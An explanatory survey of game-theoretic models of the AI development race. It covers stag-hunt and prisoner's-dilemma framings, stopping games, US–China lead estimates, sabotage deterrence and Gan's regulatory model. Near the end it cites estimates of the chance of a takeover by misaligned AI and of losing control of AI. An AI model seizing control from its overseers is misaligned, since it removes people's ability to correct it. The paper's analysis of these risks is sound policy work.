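The heads of several AI companies have warned of catastrophe while spending heavily to build the technology. That can look insincere, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show that it could be rational. If a common rule stopped all ten firms in the example, each firm's expected payoff would rise from −2 to 0. If the rule instead let them continue but halved the chance of disaster, the payoff would be

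$$0.9 \times \frac{100}{10} - 0.1 \times 50 = 9 - 5 = 4$$

Every firm would gain from such a rule. A firm that adopted the same safety measures alone would fall behind and still be exposed to the others' mistakes. It therefore makes sense for a firm to ask for regulation and keep racing until the rule takes effect.

Firms might also want regulation because it keeps competitors out. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics have raised this concern about calls to slow AI development. This motive is hard to tell apart from concern for safety, since a rule that shuts out new firms raises the profits of existing ones and, in this model, also makes the race safer. A developer's support for a rule would be better evidence of concern for safety if the rule hurt that developer more than its rivals.

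Restricting computing power isn't always safer either. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but makes a disaster less likely when the number of firms is below the critical number and more likely when it is above. A limit on chips could therefore make a disaster more likely in an industry of two or three developers. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both speed and safety.

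According to UChicago Harris, the model also implies that a firm can help by committing to a slower and safer approach, because its rivals should then slow down too. The rivals have to believe the commitment, though, and a firm that expects it to lose them the race may be unwilling to make it. A public project that put safety before speed could have a similar effect on private developers.

### What the race models assume

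These results depend on three assumptions. One is that the first developer to succeed gets most of the reward. If several developers could sell similar AI systems, a developer would lose less by coming second, which amounts to lower enmity in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. The assumption is most plausible if AI can improve itself quickly, since a small lead could then grow into a decisive one. If the gains from AI research level off, rivals would have time to catch up.

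The models also assume that a disaster hits every developer equally, whoever causes it. This fits human extinction or economic collapse, but it fits a smaller accident less well, because the company responsible might lose its customers and face lawsuits while its rivals carried on. Fear of that kind of accident gives a developer a reason to be careful, even in a race.

Finally, the argument assumes that safety work slows development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that it does, because developing AGI is faster and easier without regard for safety. It adds that a race would draw time and resources away from safety research. Some safety work does cause delay, such as months of testing before a release. But work that makes a system follow instructions more reliably may also make it sell better. If the gain to a team's score offset the loss, developers would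 have no reason to cut such work. The conflict between safety and speed is therefore likely to be worst for precautions that users don't notice, including those against rare catastrophes.

Under these assumptions the race resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that real developers face such a dilemma. In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm chooses only once, so it can't observe what its rivals do and respond. Real developers can slow down, see whether others follow, and speed up again if they don't.

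## The view that developers' own interests limit the race

People often call the competition to build AI a prisoner's dilemma, as Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the research organisation RAND do in the title of *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. This assumes that racing is each developer's best choice whatever its rival does. But if developers consider the technology dangerous enough, racing is no longer the best response to a rival that holds back. Restraint can then last without enforcement, because a developer that started racing would expect to end up worse off.

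### When the race is a stag hunt

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 1. If both hold back, each expects half of it. If only one races, it takes the whole prize, unless its AI causes a disaster, which happens with probability $p$ and leaves both with nothing. If both race, each is equally likely to finish first. The table gives a developer's expected payoff.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
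|---|---|---|
| Hold back | $1/2$ | $0$ |
| Race | $1-p$ | $(1-p)/2$ |

If its rival races, a developer always does better to race. If the rival holds back, racing has a payoff of $1-p$ and holding back has a payoff of one half, so the developer does better to hold back when $p$ is above one half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when $p$ is below one half. When $p$ is higher, the game is a stag hunt with two equilibria, in which both developers hold back or both race, and both prefer the first. The name comes from a story of two hunters who can catch a stag only together and who each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the other.

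A developer can be better off holding back even if it is unsure that its rival will do the same. If $q$ is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when $q$ is at least $(1-p)/p$. A developer therefore needs to be two thirds sure of its rival when the risk of disaster is 60 percent, but only one third sure when the risk is 75 percent.

### How bad a disaster is compared with losing

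In the game above, a disaster is no worse than coming second. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that a disaster would be far worse, so restraint is possible at much lower levels of risk. The essay is partly a reply to the writer Hunter Ash, who rejects the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Ash argues that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but building a dangerous AGI is the same as firing it, so a country that held back couldn't retaliate. He concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

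In the essay's model, nothing changes if neither side builds. If one side wins with a safe AI, it gains $W$ and the other loses as much. A disaster costs each side $d$ times $W$. Building alone is then worth

$$(1-p)\,W - p\,d\,W$$

which is negative when $p$ is above $1/(1+d)$. With $d$ at 1, this is the same game as before, and Ash's 50 percent is correct. The essay considers a $d$ of 9 fairly conservative and a $d$ of 99 plausible, which lower the threshold to 10 percent and 1 percent.

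With the same payoffs, restraint now requires $q$ to be at least $(1-p)/(p\,d)$. The last three columns below show how much a developer must trust its rival at different levels of risk.

| $d$ | Risk above which restraint is an equilibrium | 5% risk | 20% risk | 60% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | race regardless | race regardless | 67% |
| 9 | 10% | race regardless | 44% | 7% |
| 99 | 1% | 19% | 4% | 1% |

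Fear of losing doesn't affect the threshold, because it plays no part in the choice between building alone and holding back together. But it raises the amount of trust a developer needs. With $d$ at 9 and a 15 percent risk, a developer must be 63 percent sure that its rival will hold back if losing is as bad as winning is good, but only 46 percent sure if losing does it no harm.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion about states, calling the race a trust dilemma. They argue that two assumptions would lead the United States to race: that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states put survival first. They argue that the same assumptions also make a race extremely dangerous. It could lead to war between great powers or to loss of control over the AI.

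The strongest reply is that $d$ may be much smaller for the people who make the decisions. One reader of the essay commented that building superintelligence quickly could determine whether an individual dies of old age or lives almost forever. The essay's author answered that most government officials don't think about life extension. The reader replied that officials will start thinking about it at about the same time as they start taking extinction seriously. In Jones's calculations, longer lives greatly increased the risk that his society should accept, which supports the reader's view.

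For a company, $d$ could even be below 1, because shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, while the prize could be many times that. In the previous section's example of ten firms, based on the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the prize was 100 and each firm lost 50 in a disaster. A firm that raced alone would gain unless the risk was above 67 percent. At the example's 20 percent risk, the firms faced an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. The essay's argument therefore works best for governments, and for executives who weigh a catastrophe as people rather than as managers of a company.

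The essay assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so joining a race that is already under way adds no danger. If a losing developer's AI could also cause one, a second racer would make a disaster more likely, and restraint would be easier. At high levels of risk, holding back can then be the only equilibrium.

### Stopping for good

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and decide when to stop improving their technology, whereas each side in a stag hunt chooses once. Both firms improve at the same steady speed until they stop, and neither can restart. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. The danger of a disaster, which would permanently end both firms' profits, depends on the more advanced of the two technologies. Once both firms have stopped, the danger is over and they go on earning from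 what they have built.

With its rival's technology held fixed, a firm gains from continuing as long as

$$\frac{\partial \ln \pi}{\partial x} > \lambda(x)$$

where $\pi$ is its profit, $x$ is its own level of technology and $\lambda$ is the hazard, the rate at which disasters occur. In other words, the percentage by which a little more progress raises its profit has to exceed the chance that this progress causes a disaster.

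If each firm sees at once when the other stops and knows that the other is rational, the most advanced technology ends up between two bounds. The lower bound is the point where a monopolist, a firm whose rival never got started, would stop. The upper bound is the point where a firm would stop if it always assumed that its rival's technology would advance no further.

That assumption is too optimistic, because a real rival would keep advancing and take some of the extra profit. If stopping is best even under that assumption, it is best for any firm whose rival will then stop too. A firm at the upper bound knows that its rival will do so once it sees the firm stop and is left alone in the race. The lower bound holds because, in this model, a more advanced rival never reduces the percentage gain from a firm's own progress. The last firm still racing therefore has at least as much reason to continue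 as a monopolist would.

These bounds can still allow a great deal of danger. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, the market grows as technology improves, and a firm that pulls ahead also wins a larger share of it. The hazard starts at 0.2 and doubles about every 1.7 units of time. With the market growing at a rate of 0.3 and a moderate reward for pulling ahead, their formulas give the following results.

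| Stopping point | Time | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| Both bounds, if the firms always share the market equally | 1.0 | 22% |
| Lower bound (monopolist) | 1.9 | 44% |
| Upper bound (rival frozen) | 3.5 | 78% |

With these values, which are only illustrative, there is an equilibrium in which both firms stop at the upper bound. Self-interest ends the race, but by then a disaster has probably already happened. The firms accept so much danger because they consider only their own profits when they weigh the risk of disaster.

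### Delay and distrust

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. In the meantime, the firm that stopped loses business to a rival that is still advancing, and the danger continues. If the delays are long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops, and disaster is certain. If they are short, every equilibrium ends in a stop, but each firm would rather stop second, so the technology advances past the upper bound by an amount roughly proportional to the average delay.

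In a simpler version of the model with a constant hazard, racing forever is an equilibrium only if the detection rate is below

$$\bar{\omega} = \frac{r\,\alpha}{\lambda - \alpha + \beta}$$

Here $r$ is the discount rate, $\alpha$ is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and $\beta$ is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. Fudenberg and Koh set $r$ to 0.1, $\alpha$ to 0.5, $\beta$ to 0.25 and the hazard $\lambda$ to 1. If these are annual rates, firms will eventually stop if they take at most 15 years on average to notice that a rival has stopped. The limit is this long because a hazard of 1 means that a racing firm can expect a disaster within about a year, so it has little to lose by stopping. With a hazard of 0.6, the limit is 7 years.

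Distrust does more damage than delay. Suppose each firm thinks that its rival may be of a type that never stops, whatever the danger. With the same annual rates and an average delay of two years, there are three cases:

- If a firm is less than about 9 percent sure that its rival is rational, both race until disaster in every equilibrium.
- Between 9 and 17 percent, stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria, as in a stag hunt.
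- Above 17 percent, two rational firms will probably stop. At 50 percent, the chance that they race forever is at most 4 percent.

Firms need little trust in each other to hold back here because the danger is so extreme. At a hazard of 0.6, they race until disaster unless each is at least 38 percent sure that the other will hold back.

Faster news can make matters worse when trust is very low. A firm that expects to learn quickly of its rival's stop is tempted to keep racing until it has confirmation, and if both firms wait, neither stops. In one example where each firm's trust in the other is only 8 percent, they can still stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive. If it takes between 7 months and 2.3 years, they always race until disaster. Below 7 months, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a rational rival will soon follow. The harmful effect disappears in this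 example once trust exceeds about 12 percent.

Fudenberg and Koh's other 2026 paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, presents a separate model. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, describes it as a game in which two firms choose how fast to advance towards a safety threshold that rises over time. The firms adjust their pace instead of stopping for good, which is closer to what developers do when they delay a training run. In this model, firms can keep racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high.

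### Knowing how capable a rival is

Knowing a rival's abilities affects a race differently from learning that the rival has stopped. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, public knowledge of every team's ability often made the race more dangerous. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a draft published by the research organisation GovAI, attributes this result to the assumption that the team with even the slightest lead always wins.

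In their model, a lead makes winning more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and a race is more decisive if a small lead raises the chance of winning by more. Developers who learn each other's ability compete less if they are far apart, because cutting corners is unlikely to change who wins, but they have more reason to cut corners if they are close.

A common formula for such contests gives a developer with lead $\Delta$ a $1/(1+e^{-m\Delta})$ chance of winning, where $m$ measures how decisive a lead is. If $m$ is 20, a developer that is level with its rival and gains a lead of 0.1 by cutting safety work raises its chance of winning from 50 to 88 percent. If it starts 0.5 behind, the same cut leaves its chance below 0.1 percent. If $m$ is 1, the cut raises a level developer's chance only to 52.5 percent, so even close rivals gain little from it.

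Emery and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is very decisive. In less decisive races, public knowledge is often safer, because developers who don't know their position in the race keep taking risks that informed developers would avoid. The journal version, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), applies the model to states and confirms that decisive races are usually more dangerous.

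The draft also finds more danger when the loser's safety work matters as well as the winner's, because developers who are behind cut more corners and each developer is tempted to rely on the other's precautions. In the stag hunt, by contrast, a dangerous loser made restraint easier, because a developer could avoid adding to the danger by not building. In this model, both developers always build and choose only how careful to be.

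### Waiting for a rival to test the technology

A developer may also hold back because it can learn from a rival's release. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release an AI system now or later. If a released system is unsafe, it causes an accident, and the firm pays compensation and then withdraws the system. A firm that waits can test its own system privately and see whether its rival's causes an accident, but a rival that releases a safe system first keeps more than half of the market.

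The table applies their formulas to a case in which the firms' systems are either both safe or both unsafe. A safe system earns 100 in each of two periods, and an accident costs 400. Firms that release together split the earnings and the accident cost equally, while a firm that enters late gets 30 percent of the market. The first three columns assume that private tests catch every unsafe system, and the last assumes that they catch 75 percent.

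| A firm's expected payoff | 22% risk, perfect tests | 25% risk, perfect tests | 30% risk, perfect tests | 29% risk, imperfect tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both release now | 34 | 25 | 10 | 13 |
| It releases alone | 45 | 28 | −1 | 5 |
| It waits, rival releases | 23 | 23 | 21 | 21 |
| Both wait | 39 | 38 | 35 | 10 |

At a 22 percent risk, both firms release now, although they would earn more if both waited. At 25 percent, the game is a stag hunt, in which each firm releases only if it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out. At 30 percent, each firm does best by waiting, whatever its rival does.

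In the last column, both firms would earn more by releasing now, because a release reveals what the tests might miss. But each prefers to let the other take the risk, so neither releases, and the delay lowers their joint profits. Society may still benefit from the delay, since Choi and colleagues assume that firms pay for only part of the harm they cause.

Similar technologies make a harmful race more likely in this model when tests are perfect. If one firm's system is safe, the other's probably is too, so the firms will have to share the market later. That makes a head start worth more. This matters for AI because developers build their systems in much the same way.

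A company can learn from a rival's mistakes only if it survives them, so the model fits accidents that a company can pay for and put right, such as a faulty system in banking or medicine. It gives a company no reason to wait for a rival to test something that might kill everyone.

### Whose beliefs count

Whether developers hold back depends on the one that worries least. Suppose two developers both consider a disaster nine times as bad as winning is good, but one puts the risk at 5 percent and the other at 30 percent. The first will race whatever the second does. If the second knows this, it does best to race too, although it would have held back if its rival had shared its estimate of the risk.

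The essay on the stag hunt argues that cooperation should be possible, given developers' own estimates of the chance of doom. It cites Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who have put the chance at 10 percent or more. But it quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI saying only that the chance is "not zero", which could be far below the threshold for cooperation.

Public statements give some support to the stag hunt, though the speakers did not have to act on them. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. According to *Racing to Ruin*, he answered "I think so." In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer with that knowledge would still race. Amodei agreed that he would prefer everyone to slow down, but a developer could have that preference in either game.

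Trust is also harder when there are more developers. If a developer has five rivals and thinks each has an independent 90 percent chance of holding back, the chance that all five do is only 59 percent. Even a developer that shares its rivals' fears therefore needs good evidence of what they are doing. Released models show roughly how capable a rival is, which can intensify a close race. They don't show whether the rival has stopped training its next model, so the information that would help developers end the race is harder to get.

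## The view that arriving first is worth the risk

A state or developer that takes the danger of AI seriously may still prefer to race. If whoever builds transformative AI first gains lasting power over everyone else, losing the race to a hostile rival could be worse than a higher chance of an accident. People make this argument mostly about the United States and China. It depends heavily on whether a lead would last.

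### The case for racing

A country that automated its economy first could grow faster than its rivals and spend the extra output on chips, research and weapons. It might use AI to break into other countries' computer systems, and its companies could capture world markets before anyone else had a comparable product.

Leopold Aschenbrenner made an early version of the case in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites him for the idea that thorough safety testing is an "alignment tax" that the United States can't accept in a race with China. But he also argued that the country could use part of a comfortable lead to get safety right.

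That second idea has become common. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Dario Amodei as writing that democracies can slow down only by the length of their companies' lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China. His company, Anthropic, says the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, but would have to close gaps in export controls and stop Chinese developers from training on the outputs of American models (distillation). Anthropic would also gain commercially from both measures.

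The United States and China keep racing to build more powerful models even as they express concern about the risks, according to the Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). They may not have the same goal. *Two Loops* (2026), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes a Chinese strategy based on getting AI used everywhere and improving it step by step, rather than on a single breakthrough.

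A made-up example shows how much depends on the cost of losing. Suppose a catastrophe would cost a country 100 and coming second would cost it $L$. Racing raises its chance of coming first from 30 to 80 percent, and the chance of a catastrophe from 5 to 10 percent. The expected losses are

$$\text{racing: } 0.10 \times 100 + 0.90 \times 0.20 \times L = 10 + 0.18L$$

$$\text{holding back: } 0.05 \times 100 + 0.95 \times 0.70 \times L = 5 + 0.665L$$

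so racing is better if $L$ is above about 10. The country should race even if it thinks that coming second is only about a tenth as bad as a catastrophe. If racing raised the risk of a catastrophe to 30 percent, $L$ would have to be nearly 50. The example takes the rival's behaviour as fixed, although a rival might race harder in response.

Racing can look even better to a country that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. *Strategic Preemption* calls the extra motive a "saviour premium":

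$$D \, (\pi_{self} - \pi_{rival})$$

Here $D$ is the damage from a disaster and each $\pi$ is the chance that a side's AI is safe. If $D$ is 1,000 and a country thinks its own AI has a 90 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has an 80 percent chance, keeping the rival from arriving first is worth 100, on top of any prize. This extra value grows with $D$, so the people most afraid of a disaster can have the strongest reason to hurry. Both sides may reason this way, but at most one can be right that its AI is safer.

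### When a lead becomes permanent

Coming second would do much less harm if the leader's advantage were temporary. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models two competing economies to find when a lead fades and when it compounds. The model tracks how far ahead the leader is in the quality of its technology ($x$), in how widely its economy uses AI ($z$) and in hardware ($h$). Some versions also track a gap in other capital. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so doubling the gap squares the ratio. For example, a leader whose technology was 1.5 times as good would then have technology 2.25 times as good.

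Once the initial head start is over, and as long as hardware is plentiful, the gaps change at the rates

$$\dot{x} = \lambda_x x + \beta z, \qquad \dot{z} = \rho x + \lambda_z z$$

The links $\beta$ and $\rho$ widen the gaps. Wider use gives the leader experience and data that improve its technology ($\beta$), and better technology encourages wider use ($\rho$). Imitation and the spread of knowledge narrow the gaps, which makes $\lambda_x$ and $\lambda_z$ negative. The lead then fades if

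$$\lambda_x \lambda_z > \beta \rho$$

and otherwise grows. Suppose each gap would halve every three and a half years on its own, so both $\lambda$s are −0.2. If $\beta$ and $\rho$ are both 0.1, equal gaps halve every seven years. If both are 0.3, the gaps double every seven years instead.

In this model, when research feedback is strong enough to outweigh imitation, $\lambda_x$ is positive and any initial lead grows, however small.

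A hardware shortage initially holds the leader back, because it can't use AI as widely as it would like. But the leader can spend its extra income on hardware that the follower can't afford, and the shortage then protects its lead. The lead grows during a shortage if

$$\beta \mu > \lambda_x (\lambda_h + \mu)$$

where $\lambda_h$ is the rate at which a hardware gap closes on its own. The number $\mu$ measures how strongly extra income turns into extra hardware, and corresponds roughly to the share of GDP that goes into AI infrastructure. In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, the gaps close by about 15 percent a year, $\beta$ is 0.2 and $\mu$ is 5 percent. The lead fades, but so slowly that most of it remains after 20 years. By the formula, it would grow if $\mu$ were above about 6.4 percent.

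Slow investment in other capital only delays these outcomes. If the links between technology and use are strong enough to widen the gap, the gap keeps widening no matter how slowly firms invest.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen inputs and head starts of 3 to 24 months. The lead faded in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. Of these extreme cases, 96 percent included research feedback.

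The shares reflect the chosen inputs more than the real world. Sytsma drew $\lambda_x$ at random from between −0.3 and 0.5, so it was positive in about five eighths of the simulations, which guarantees that a lead grows. In the rest, the lead faded somewhat more than half the time. There is also no evidence on how strong $\beta$ and $\rho$ would be, and Sytsma let them range from 0 to 1.

The model may exaggerate how far the two economies would diverge. A follower that is far behind has more to copy, and Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster when the gap was large, the gap would grow very large but not without limit. The model also assumes that AI can replace all human labour and never causes a disaster, so it can help estimate how much arriving first is worth if all goes well, but not whether that is worth the risk.

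### How far behind China is

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The estimate counts the months since the best American models had the score on the Epoch Capabilities Index that the best Chinese models have now. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that this lag differs from the time a follower will need to reach today's frontier, and nobody can observe that time yet.

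In December 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated from Epoch's figure that China was about 6 to 7 months behind. The real lag may be longer, because Epoch dates models by their public release. OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's author would add about two months for this.

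ChinaTalk also estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't learn from American progress. This figure builds on work by the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Based on how AI has improved with computing power in the past, that advantage alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. The think tank then estimated that distillation shortens the lead by about 6.5 months, based partly on DeepSeek's experiments with training small models on the outputs of its R1 model.

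Subtracting 6.5 from 13 gives a lag close to the one Epoch observes. That is reassuring, but the evidence on distillation is thin, and ChinaTalk thinks Chinese developers also benefit from buying training data and practice tasks cheaply a few months after American firms paid full price, and from copying methods that others have already shown to work. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI doubts that such benefits can make up for a tenfold difference in computing power. Even a developer that understood a rival's new method at once would need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

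Some reports suggest a much smaller gap. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models were just 3 percent behind in October, compared with 15 percent earlier in the year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, calls this the smallest gap on record. The figure compares scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on one benchmark, LiveBench. On another index, the best Chinese model was 28 percent behind the best American one in late November, with a score of 47 against 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. These percentages depend too much on the choice of test to show how durable a lead is.

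Tom's Hardware reports that the lag could grow to nine months, as the United States restricts rented chips and American companies make distillation harder. Anthropic says its new safeguards may have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. But the safeguards mainly hide a model's reasoning. ChinaTalk notes that a coding model's actions remain visible, and a developer can run tests to check whether the code is worth copying.

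The lag has stayed near seven months for several years, which suggests that the American lead is neither shrinking nor growing quickly. This does little to reassure people who fear that AI will speed up AI research. If American progress became ten times faster, a seven-month lead would equal almost six years of progress at today's pace.

The lag also measures only the quality of models. China's government is promoting AI in manufacturing, health care and education, as the researcher Kyle Chan told a House committee, and low prices could help Chinese models spread. China could then trail in Sytsma's $x$ but lead in $z$. His simulations don't cover this case, because the same side always starts ahead in both.

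### What a US slowdown would cost

ChinaTalk concludes that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the American lead than many people think. One option is to limit the computing power that American developers use. Each further step in capability takes several times more computing power, so giving up a large share would shorten the lead by less than one might expect. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power gives a 13-month lead, each doubling adds a little over three months, and American developers that gave up half their computing power would still be about ten months ahead, not counting any distillation.

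Another option is to hold finished models back for longer while developers test them. If American companies waited six more months, Chinese developers would have to learn from models that were six months older. The gap between the best models each side has built might then hardly change, even if the gap between public models shrank. But ChinaTalk points out that the delay doesn't slow the growth of capabilities inside the companies.

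These estimates would be too optimistic if Chinese developers depended less on American models. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, suspects that Chinese developers use distillation because it is cheaper than hiring experts to produce training data, and that China has plenty of people who could do that work. He adds that distilled data mostly prepares a model for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training where the largest improvements happen.

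When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough for the United States to slow down, none had a clear answer. Qian argues that many of China's supposed advantages matter little at the frontier. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but lacks the advanced chips to use it on. If each American lead only prompts calls for a larger one, the United States will never take the time for safety that its lead was supposed to provide.

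### How fear of coming second can ruin both sides

As in the earlier example of ten firms, two sides can each have good reason to race although both expect to lose. *Strategic Preemption* works out for which values of the prize this happens. Let $V$ be the value of the prize, $I$ the cost of deploying the AI, and $\pi$ the chance that it is safe. A disaster costs each side $D$, whoever causes it. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

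$$\text{deploy first: } \pi V - (1-\pi)D - I, \qquad \text{let the rival deploy: } -(1-\pi)D$$

The disaster term is the same in both, so deploying first is better whenever $V$ is above $I/\pi$. But it has a positive expected payoff only when

$$V > \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

With $\pi$ at 80 percent, $I$ at 10 and $D$ at 500, a side prefers to deploy first if the prize is worth more than 12.5, but expects to gain only if it is worth more than 137.5. Between these values, each side deploys even though both would be better off if neither did. A worse disaster widens this range. If $D$ doubles, the upper limit rises to 262.5 and the lower one stays at 12.5.

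Nuclear deterrence works differently. A country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so the full damage from a war counts against striking.

The result depends on the assumption that the race is already under way and neither side expects the other to stop. In a stag hunt, a worse disaster does make restraint more attractive.

The result also depends on the winner taking nearly everything. If the follower kept 40 percent of the value, the prize would have to exceed 62.5 instead of 12.5 before a side preferred to deploy first. China's record as a close follower suggests that the follower might keep a large share, unless research feedback let the leader widen its lead.

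### Sabotage as a deterrent

A country that is about to lose the race could also attack its rival's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no great power would let another gain sole control of a superintelligent AI, and that each could sabotage the other's attempt by hacking its training runs or, in the extreme, bombing its data centres. They call this form of deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction". If both sides expect sabotage, each has much less reason to race for dominance. If a rival could stop nine out of ten such projects, the expected prize would fall by 90 percent.

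Critics, including analysts at RAND, doubt that the threat would work this well. A state may not be able to tell from outside whether a data centre is running an ordinary product or training a decisive model, whereas a missile launch is easy to recognise. If progress comes mainly from better software, there may be no large new project to detect. An attack might also achieve little, because a developer can keep copies of its models and code in several places and resume work within months. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could also start a war, so a rival might not believe the threat.

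Waiting for clear evidence could make sabotage useless. Sytsma tested what happens if the follower starts to restrict the leader's technology and hardware once the leader's income is five times its own. Medium-strength restrictions prevented a 100-fold gap in 68 percent of the cases without research feedback, but in only 6 percent of those with it. A state that fears research feedback therefore has a reason to strike early, when it is least sure that the danger is real. A rival that expects this has a reason to hide its work and hurry.

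The threat of sabotage still weakens the case for racing. The more decisive a lead would be, the more a rival would risk to prevent it, so a country can't count on reaching lasting dominance unopposed.

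## Whether agreements and rules can slow the race

Developers could also slow down by agreement. In one example, Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes that three racing developers would get through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If both figures are right, Gan calculates, a common rule would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 6 percent.

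### How delay reduces the danger

The period starts when AI can automate the engineering side of machine learning, and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power between customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research, which gets a fixed 5 percent. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the developers decide. The hazard at any moment is

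$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\right] e^{-S}$$

Here $F$ is how capable AI has become, $h$ is the danger of having such AI in use, $k$ is the danger of each further step, and $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge. This stock grows with time, and a year's growth cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by almost two thirds.

Delay therefore leaves people exposed for more months at each level, but with safer AI. In Gan's example, the gain in safety far outweighs the longer exposure. If time added no safety knowledge, slowing down would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow development. Nobody has measured how fast safety knowledge grows. Gan sets the rate to match another judgement from the AI Futures Project, that a year's pause would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent.

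The rule that maximises the developers' joint payoff limits capability research to 0.06 percent of their computing power, compared with 50 percent when they race. Development still continues, because computing power grows about 2,900-fold in 69 months. By then, 0.06 percent is more than a developer's entire stock at the start. Milder rules achieve much less. The best rule that delays the end of the period by at most a year leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

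### The prize and the harm to others

Gan asks how much an extra month must reduce the total hazard before a developer will accept the delay. A rule made for the whole industry should accept the month if the reduction is larger than the monthly discount rate $r$. A racing developer accepts it only if the reduction is larger than

$$r + (N-1)\,r + \kappa\,(N-1)\,\pi$$

where $N$ is the number of developers. The middle term is there because a catastrophe would ruin every developer, but each counts only its own loss. The last term comes from the contest for the prize, with $\kappa$ for how much a month's head start improves a developer's odds and $\pi$ for the prize's share of the industry's value. In the example the three terms are 0.25, 0.5 and 7.5 percent, so a racing developer demands 33 times as much safety for a month's delay as the industry would.

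Competition and ignored harm multiply each other's effect on the risk, so removing either one would eliminate most of it. A developer that ignores two thirds of the harm it does gives three times too much weight to everything it gains from speed, including its better odds of winning. If the prize no longer depended on speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 12 percent. If developers instead counted all the harm but still competed, it would fall to 33 percent.

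Gan repeats the exercise, using his formula to find the length of the period when the risk at full speed is 25 percent. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave that figure in 2022 as the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100.

| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Capability research under the rule, share of computing power | 0.06% | 0.72% |
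| Length of the period under the rule | 69 months | 48 months |
| Part of the risk reduction from ending the contest, if it ends first | 91% | 69% |
| The same, if developers first count all the harm | 39% | 20% |

Surveys of AI researchers report median risks of only 5 to 10 percent, though not for development this fast. Gan can't fit his model to the assumed speed if the risk is below about 12 percent, because discounting and the harm developers don't count would push them to go faster than that even without a contest.

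He also chose $\kappa$ so that racing developers would pick 50 percent. The model therefore shows how strong the contest must be for developers who know the danger to go that fast. It can't rule out the simpler explanation that they think the danger is small.

### One careful developer, or no secrets

If only one of the three developers adopts the 0.06 percent limit, the other two reduce the share of their computing power used for research only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, a reduction about a quarter as large as when the limit binds all three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also expect a careful firm to slow its rivals, but in Gan's example the effect is small.

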